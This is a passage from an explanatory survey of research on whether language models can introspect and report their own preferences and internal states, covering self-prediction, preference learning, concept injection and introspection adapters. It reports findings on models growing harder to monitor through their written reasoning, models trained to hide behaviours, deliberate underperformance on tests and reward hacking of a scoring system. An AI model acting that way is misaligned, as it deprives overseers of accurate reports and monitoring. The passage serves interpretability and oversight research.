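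Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on model-generated text can also increase models' control over their written reasoning. A model with more control won't necessarily use it to hide anything, and OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for what an observer could detect. But OpenAI says that together they indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

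The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same trend in models it tested before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

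In one test, AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less. Both times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took.

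Models don't need written reasoning for most choices of wording. Pythia-1b chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" in a single pass through its layers. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about subject–verb agreement before choosing "are" could probably have made the same choice without it. Written reasoning might still influence a model's verdict on an unusual sentence, such as the one about Danielle's popsicle.

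GPT-6 Astra's results make this uncertainty relevant to much harder problems. When a model like this writes out a solution to a competition problem, the steps may have produced the answer, or they may describe a correct method that the network didn't use, as Haiku's carried 1 did. The solution would look the same either way, so researchers would have to alter a step and see whether the answer changed.

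## Models trained on hidden preferences and then asked to state them

Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 in addition because many people have described it in writing. A better test of self-report would use a rule that the model follows but has never seen in words. Researchers can run such a test by training a model on choices that follow hidden preferences, then asking it what those preferences are.

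### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set models an easier task. They gave a model the start of a text and asked for a detail of the reply it would give, such as the second letter. The model had to answer without first writing the reply or any reasoning. If it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer was "u".

Each model was trained on 30,000 examples about itself, then tested on kinds of text not in the training set. A second model was trained on the same facts about the first. If the training examples contained everything a predictor could use, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself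 and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

The models' predictions also changed along with their behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other questions. Without further training in predicting itself, GPT-4o made predictions that matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

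One objection is that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. Song and colleagues point out that the study doesn't control for similarity between models, whereas their own comparison of very similar models does. Another model's quirks may simply be hard for GPT-4o to learn.

Another objection is that the models may succeed without introspecting. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and then reading off the "u" in later ones. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model information that an outsider can't get from the prompt. But they argue that it doesn't require the model to represent its own internal states, which they consider necessary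 for introspection.

A model that simulates itself also learns only what it would write. Similarly, a speaker can silently try out "The keys to the cabinet is" and report that they wouldn't say it. The report may be accurate, but the speaker has learned nothing about why they prefer "are".

### Learning a character's preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing reasons. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. The options had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which option the character preferred but never mentioned the weights.

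Each character chooses the option with the higher utility:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, $p_i$ is the character's weight for that attribute, and the fraction converts the value to a scale from 0 to 1. One character in a later version of the experiment is Gregor Samsa, the man who turns into an insect in Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, who is choosing a washing machine. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

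| Attribute and range | Gregor's weight | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 decibels | 100 | 70 (0.75) | 50 (0.25) |
| Price, €300–€1,300 | −40 | 800 (0.5) | 400 (0.1) |
| Capacity, 5–10 kg | −60 | 8 (0.6) | 6 (0.2) |
| Cycle, 30–130 minutes | 20 | 80 (0.5) | 60 (0.3) |
| Warranty, 0–10 years | 10 | 5 (0.5) | 10 (1.0) |

Machine A has a utility of 75 − 20 − 36 + 10 + 5 = 34, and machine B has 25 − 4 − 12 + 6 + 10 = 25, so Gregor chooses A. Most people would probably prefer B, which is quieter and cheaper and has a longer warranty, but this Gregor loves noise. A model that relied on common sense would get both his choices and his reasons wrong.

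After training the models, the researchers had them make new choices and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the secret ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices, because those were in other conversations.

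The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used (0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). When the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge therefore explains very little of the trained models' success.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. These are not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their experiments with people choosing homes, although those people had not been trained to report their weights.

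This training also helped the models report preferences the researchers had not taught. For new characters and new kinds of choice, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense is useful here. A model might assume that most shoppers want a quiet machine, and the training might have taught it to turn such assumptions into more accurate numbers.

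### Accurate choices before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models so that they could examine the networks. They taught five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, the preferences of 100 characters, again with five attributes each. They left the models' original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

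For each character, they compared three lists of five weights: the secret weights $p$, the weights $\hat p$ that best explained the model's choices, and the weights $\tilde p$ that the model reported. Their two measures were

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p)$$

Suppose a model has learned Gregor's weights perfectly but reports the common-sense weights −80, −70, 40, −30 and 40. Its decision performance is 1, but its faithfulness is about −0.50.

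The 32-billion-weight model learned to make good choices long before it could report its preferences. At an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness was 0.25. By a later checkpoint, decision performance had risen slightly to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model on any reports.

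Before training, most of the models reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on the characters' choices disrupted this match, and only the largest Qwen3 model recovered it. All five sizes reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but the models with four billion and eight billion weights had negative faithfulness after training. Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain why these reports were worse than unrelated guesses.

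Not every model shows the delay. In Gemma 4 models, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low, and only the 31-billion-parameter version ever scored well on both. The large Qwen3 model's faithfulness also didn't collapse early in training when it reasoned in writing before answering, though the researchers checked only one training run. A model that reasons in writing might work through several hypothetical choices and infer its preference weights from them, much as an outside observer would.

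### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a change inside the network that could explain the improvement. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and measured how the model's choices and reports changed. These removals affected the faithful checkpoint five to six layers earlier than the unfaithful one, out of 64 layers.

They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in an early enough layer. Information moves through the layers in order, so if the middle layers put a preference into words, they can't use what a later layer adds. The later layers could still use it to pick machine A.

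To test this, they trained adapters on only some layers of the 14-billion-weight model, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40. Its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, faithfulness was about zero or negative. The improvement therefore depended on which layers they trained, not just how many.

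This is good evidence that the location of the information matters, but it doesn't explain why the largest model's preferences moved to earlier layers during ordinary training. The researchers leave that question open.

### Testing whether reports and choices share a cause

A report can be faithful without being grounded. One model might store a single copy of the fact that Gregor likes noise, and use it both to choose a machine and to describe his preferences. Another might store two copies, one for choosing and one for describing. Both models' reports would be faithful, but if a researcher altered only the copy the second model uses for choosing, its report would stay the same.

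To look for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small additional adapters. Both adapters in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was trained on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well, the early model's faithfulness was below 0.3, and the late model's was above 0.9.

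They then used integrated gradients, the attribution method that can also score the words in a sentence, to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. If $a$ is the list of scores for choices and $b$ the list for reports, their similarity is

$$\text{attribution similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts that score 3, 1 and 0 for choices. If they score 3, 0 and 1 for reports, the similarity is 0.9, because the same part scores highest in both tasks. If they instead score 0, 1 and 3 for reports, the similarity is 0.1.

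The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the adapters contributed most to both tasks at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, they contributed most to reports at layer 38 but to choices at layer 49. This fits the idea that the information came too late for the report.

The researchers also tested the overlap by switching off all but the adapter parts that mattered most for one task, then running the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their normal effect.

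This is stronger evidence for grounding than a correlation between reports and choices, because it shows that the same parts of the network affect both. The method also doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle work on reports that people can't check.

But all 32 faithful models build on the same late checkpoint and all 32 unfaithful ones on the same early checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints could have contributed to the result. To see whether attribution similarity also tracks faithfulness within one model, Atkinson and colleagues compared the 100 characters in the early checkpoint. Its reports were more faithful for some characters than for others, but the correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

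The scores of the faithful and unfaithful models also overlap, so the method can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right answer without relying on what drives its choices.

### Stored knowledge and live decisions

Even if the same stored information produces a model's choices and reports, the model may not be observing itself as it decides. In the reporting task, it never states a choice, and nobody knows whether it makes one internally. It could have learned that Gregor likes noisy washing machines and use this fact for both tasks. Similarly, a friend who knew Gregor well could shop for him and describe his taste without introspecting. Because the models answer as characters, their reports may be more like knowledge about someone else than self-knowledge.

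Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a related problem. Researchers often train a model to change its internal state, then check whether its report changes. But the training may change the report directly, without the report depending on the new state. For example, training on Gregor's choices could teach a model to choose noisy machines and, separately, to say that he likes noise. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results. The evidence of shared parts makes two fully separate routes less likely in the large Qwen3 model, but it doesn't rule out a single stored fact that the model uses both to choose and to report.

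In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) examined a model that described itself as risk-seeking after being trained to take risky gambles. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to produce the same self-descriptions. Since the list was the same for every prompt, it contained no information about how the model made any particular choice. The corresponding list for a model trained to write insecure code was almost unrelated, which suggests that the two self-descriptions don't come from a single general ability to introspect.

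A single fixed list can't explain how a model reports different weights for 100 characters, but a stored fact about each character could. Morris and Plunkett argue that relying on such facts may fail in unfamiliar situations. If an unusual prompt made the model ignore noise once, a report from stored knowledge would still describe Gregor's usual preference. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports can rely on correlated information instead of the signal they describe, and that training on interventions reduces this problem.

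Whether the models have privileged access depends on what evidence an outsider has. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider can't work out Gregor's weights from one conversation, but can estimate them by asking the model to make many choices, as the researchers did.

### Training models to describe what they have learned

If models store such facts, researchers may be able to train them to reveal more. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix someone's spelling. They then trained one adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

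They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they have been trained not to admit to. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The technique worked better in larger models. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Even a simple adapter that added one fixed list of numbers at a single layer more than doubled the 14-billion-weight model's rate compared with using no adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information and need only a small adjustment to report it.

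But the adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, often ones from the adapter's own training. When the researchers applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of its reports mentioned such underperformance. The figure was 15.8% for comparable models without this behaviour, so a user who didn't know which kind of model they had would learn fairly little from a single report of underperformance.

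A model with the adapter can also describe its behaviour without identifying the reason for it. One model had learned 52 behaviours that exploited flaws in an automated scoring system. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never reported that it was trying to satisfy the scoring system.

Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection as Binder and colleagues define it. Adding an adapter also changes the model that gives the report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* acknowledges the same issue with its own method, although it finds that a model learns to explain its own computations better than other models learn to explain them. Singh and colleagues argue that this advantage could come from the design of the network, because a model already uses the format of its own activations, while another model has to learn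 to translate them.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's descriptions of itself can keep up with changes in its behaviour, even when it learned them from fixed examples that are partly wrong. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the explanations often matched the trained model's current behaviour better than the behaviour in the training examples. In a test with Qwen3-8B, this worked when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, but failed when 60% or fewer did.

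### A version with a rule of usage

None of these experiments tests whether a model can report a rule for using language. The closest is an older study, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to classify short strings of words by rules such as whether they contained "lizard". GPT-3 learned ten rules with over 90% accuracy, but in 200 tests it never stated the correct rule. GPT-4 stated the correct rule 72% of the time, but its prompt included labelled examples, so it could have worked out the rule from them as any reader could.

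A test of usage could replace Gregor's five attributes with five features of a noun phrase: whether the hearer knows what it refers to, whether it refers to something specific, whether it is plural, whether its noun is countable and whether it has a modifier. Researchers would give each feature a random weight and use the weights to choose between two invented articles, "bem" and "tol". They would train a model on many sentences containing these articles, then ask it in a new conversation how much each feature affects its choice.

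The model couldn't have learned the answer from a grammar book. To check that it wasn't relying on general ideas about articles, the researchers could train a nearly identical model with different weights and see whether each model's report fitted its own choices better than the other's. If so, this would show that a model can learn a rule of usage from examples and put it into words, which most native speakers can't do for "a" and "the".

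It would not show that the model's explanation for choosing "bem" in a particular sentence was based on what caused that choice. To test that, researchers could find the activations that carry hearer knowledge and weaken their effect on the choice of article in just one sentence. A report grounded in the model's decision should then give hearer knowledge less weight than usual for that sentence, while a report that only repeated a stored rule would give it the same weight as before.

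## Detecting a change made to a model's internal activity

An engineer who weakened the effect of hearer knowledge on one choice between "bem" and "tol" would change the model's activations but not the text. Since 2025, researchers have been testing the simpler question of whether a model can notice such a change at all. If the text is the same either way, the model can't learn of the change from the text, so an accurate report has to depend on something inside the network.

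### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey introduced a method called concept injection and used it on Anthropic's Claude models. The first step is to find a direction that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey asked a model "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The second step is to add that difference to the model's activations while it deals with something else:

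$$v = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar a, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the model's activations for bread, $\bar a$ is the average for other words, $h$ is the activations in the new conversation, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If $a_{\text{bread}}$ is (5, 1) and $\bar a$ is (3, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1). Injecting $v$ at strength 2 changes activations of (4, 4) to (8, 2).

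In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. The model then had to say whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. An AI judge counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise a model injected with the concept of bread could write "bread", read it back and work out that the concept had been injected.

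At the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Random directions had to be about four times as strong before the model noticed any of them, and even then it claimed a detection in only nine of 100 trials. Lindsey also considered whether the model was claiming to detect a thought just so it could talk about the injected concept. A new version of the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, but the success rate barely changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

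In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had influenced the reply, although the model denied detecting it. Very strong injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. However, only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

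Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and points out that nothing like an injection happens in training or normal use. The experiments used few prompts, and a direction labelled "bread" may also represent other things. Researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. If the model also describes the thought as "overly intense", that description may be made up.

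### Whether the model meant to say "bread"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking someone about their choice of words. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but then filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it had been an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the bread direction added to the activations for the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the bread direction after the answer, while the model was reading the follow-up question. The model was apparently deciding whether it had meant the word by checking it against activations from before the answer. This ability would have been useful before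 the experiment, since users sometimes write the beginning of a model's reply to manipulate it.

When the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended choosing a face they had rejected. The model's "I meant to say that" depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was not the real one, since Lindsey had inserted both the word and the concept.

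### A general tendency to answer yes

A model whose activity has been disturbed might say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Small models are less reliable. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked disturbed models questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They concluded that stronger injections made the models more likely to say yes in general, but no more sensitive to the injection.

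Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, stranger questions. Injections at many layers made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so they concentrated on layers where this didn't happen. Even there, in one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims. But a good share of the detections may occur because injection makes the model more likely to agree with odd statements, especially about itself.

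### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at various layers and strengths, running more than 60,000 trials on Qwen alone. Among coherent replies, Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

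The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen is prone to producing the word in general, and gives it a probability of 97% when told to "Name a word". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, injecting "violin" should at least have produced guesses like "music".

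Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. When the guess is right, that is because the injection makes the model more likely to write the word, as it would in any other conversation. They tested this account in three further ways:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model claimed a detection when the word appeared without an injection.
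- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones took up to about 43, as if the injection needed time to overcome "apple".

This is good evidence that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate. Lederman and Mahowald compare the result with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a reaction in themselves and then supply a likely cause. The concept still affects whether a model detects the injection, even if the model can't name it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and in another model detection ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees".

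### A default answer of no

The 0% and 97% come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), in which Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 500 concepts.

They first ruled out the simplest mechanism, a single direction in the activations that leads to "yes". With only one such direction, subtracting the activations for "trees" from those for "bread" might trigger a detection, or the reverse subtraction might, but not both, because the results point in opposite directions. Yet both subtractions triggered detections in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

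The mechanism they found has two stages. In the later layers, features they call gates favour the answer "no", and are most active when nothing has disturbed the model. Just after the injection, a very large number of other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to disturbances in different directions. Each has a small effect, but together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

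Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues restored 200 gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity during an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Restoring the gates had less effect on naming. In a test where the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply and the model only had to fill in the concept, restoring the gates lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%.

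The gates seem to develop after a model has learned to predict text. Before any further training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. At the same injection strength, the finished model detected injections about as often, but it never claimed to detect one in trials without an injection. Judging by these figures, the later training mostly taught the model to say no when nothing had been injected.

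To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, it couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It could after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and trains it to favour the better one. In a smaller repeat, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate after training on such pairs, but 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone. Pairs from any one topic area were enough to produce the effect. The researchers don't know why training on pairs has this effect.

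Later training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. Developers teach models to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used another task and found a similar separation between reporting a change and identifying the changed word. The researchers disturbed one of ten words, or none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token, so they needed no AI judge. Across three models and six sets of labels, accuracy on disturbed trials averaged between 44% and 66%, although the researchers had selected the concepts that worked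 best. One group of attention heads mainly affected whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer mainly affected which word it chose.

The researchers then took an undisturbed run and replaced the activity of both groups of heads. The first group received its activity from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads received theirs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the word from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the other word in under 5%. Its reports therefore depended on the later heads, even when their activity no longer matched what had happened to the words.

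### Altering only the prompt

A model that correctly says "I detect an injected thought" may be responding to anything unusual rather than to the injection specifically. Lindsey's design can't distinguish these explanations, because the only unusual trials are those with an injection. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial that changed only the text. In these trials, before the usual question, the prompt told the model at length that it was obsessed with a topic such as sushi and had to mention it in every reply.

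With only two possible answers, Gemma 3 27B classified none of the ordinary trials as injections. It correctly identified 10.9% of the real injections, but also classified 48.5% of the trials with an altered prompt as injections. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a page-long prompt insisting on sushi does put the concept of sushi into the model's activations, and "injected thought" was the closer of the two available answers. The real injections may also have had a weaker effect than the prompt.

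Singh and colleagues therefore let the models choose a third answer, "prompt manipulation". The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded to one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | "No change" | "Injected thought" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

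If all three kinds of trial are equally common, an answer of "injected thought" is right 58% of the time (40.2 out of 69.2), compared with 33% for guessing. An answer of "altered prompt" is right only 32% of the time. So Llama's answers carry some information about injections, but it can't recognise a manipulation in its own prompt. These results come from the injection settings that gave the most correct answers. They also varied widely between concepts, and with another wording Llama was near chance.

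Singh and colleagues conclude that success on a test with two answers shows sensitivity to irregularity, not to interventions in particular. They also want evidence that a model represents its own states as such. They wouldn't call it introspection if a program printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold, even though the program would often be right. They accept that even passing their test would not settle whether a model represents its states in this way.

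*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report is grounded, doesn't come from reading the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Part of this dispute is about how broadly to define introspection. Under a minimal definition, which requires only a faithful and grounded report, "something is unusual" could qualify in many of these trials, but "someone injected a thought" goes beyond the evidence the model seems to have.

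Concept injection at least avoids a flaw that Singh and colleagues found in tests where models predict labels derived from activations. In those tests, a model can often guess the label from the words alone. One test took its labels from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, and many of the sentences described everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that one loved or hated her. The model could therefore predict a label by judging the conduct. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels, the probe picked out an arbitrary direction instead. The labels it produced were still derived from the activations, just as before, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

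### Finding the altered sentence

Asking a model where a change happened, not whether one did, avoids the bias towards answering yes. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and disturbed the activations for every word of one sentence. The prompt said that one or more sentences might have been altered "from the inside" and asked which. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

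On the same trials, a probe predicted the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model was about to answer. To keep the size of the disturbance comparable between layers, the researchers scaled it to the model's own activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, r\, \hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is a vector of length 1, $r$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ was 4 in the main comparison, so the disturbance was four times the typical length of the activations.

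| Stage of training and place of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens, first layer | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, first layer | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, six layers later | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the location of the change was almost perfectly readable from the activations, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. By the end of training, the model could usually answer correctly, without any preference training. This doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, because their models had to decide whether anything had happened, while the question here presupposes that something did.

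The last row shows the risk of drawing conclusions from one setting, since someone who had tried only the later layer might have concluded that the model was poor at this task. Rubin and colleagues had found that the first layer gave the best answers, so 89.6% is close to the model's best performance.

Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. A separate test also used networks with random weights but asked no question. When the disturbance was eight times the usual size, a probe using activations from 256 tokens after the list was still right 21.5% of the time. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones whatever the weights are, so a large disturbance leaves traces all over the network, and finding them with a probe doesn't show that the network is aware of them.

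### Why a model may not report what its activations contain

A machine could measure the difference between "ferry" and "furry" in the speech of Kelly R., the student from Philadelphia, but she couldn't report it herself. Similarly, a probe can detect information in a model's activity that the model can't report. The probe in the sentence experiment learned from 288 labelled trials where the information was and how to turn it into a number from 1 to 9. The model had no examples, so it would have needed an existing way to turn the same information into the right digit.

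Language models may lack a route from their internal activity to their reports about it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights, whether their computation had been altered. Altered runs got higher detection scores than unaltered ones 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in two of the models, a probe could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. After training on this kind of report, one model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, which suggests that training can build the route.

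A change to a model's internal activity may also affect some kinds of answer and not others. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it tended to be less confident when its activations had been altered. By the same measure, its confidence separated the two kinds of run 64.7% of the time. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for a state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behaviour and was still readable at the point where they formed their answers. The models could be trained to name it without error, but without that training they reported it hardly more often than in control trials.

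In other cases a route from the injection to the model's report exists, but something later in the network blocks it. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which their models had reported detecting nothing, and worked out what the answer would have been if the network had stopped at a middle layer. The odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher there than in trials without an injection, but fell again in the last layers. Injections lowered these odds on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise. Detections also jumped when Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, which is consistent with this kind of blocking.

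A model can therefore wrongly answer "no" for at least two reasons. If later layers suppress the information, changing the prompt or slightly adjusting the network may bring it out. If no part of the network uses the information to answer, the model has to learn to do so, and researchers then have to check that it hasn't just learned a trick that works only for one kind of disturbance.

### From disturbances to ordinary choices

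Concept injection is strong evidence against the view, held by Sarkar and others, that a model's account of its output can't reflect the process that produced it. Changing a model's activations while keeping the text the same can change its reports about itself. In the bread experiment, the relevant activations preceded the word the model was asked about.

When a model writes "The keys to the cabinet are" in normal use, nothing has been injected, so the correct answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is no. A perfect detector would give that answer whether the model chose "are" because "keys" is plural or because it had seen the phrase many times. To explain its choice, the model has to identify what was in its activations, which is what models do worst in these experiments. If a model notices a large disturbance but misidentifies it as "apple", there is little reason to trust its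 account of a small, normal signal such as the number of a noun.

A model that can detect when its processing is unusual might still be able to warn users that its judgement of a sentence is less reliable than normal, as a drop in confidence like Qwen2.5-7B's could. But nobody has shown that the mechanisms that respond to injections also respond to the ordinary difficulties of an unusual sentence.

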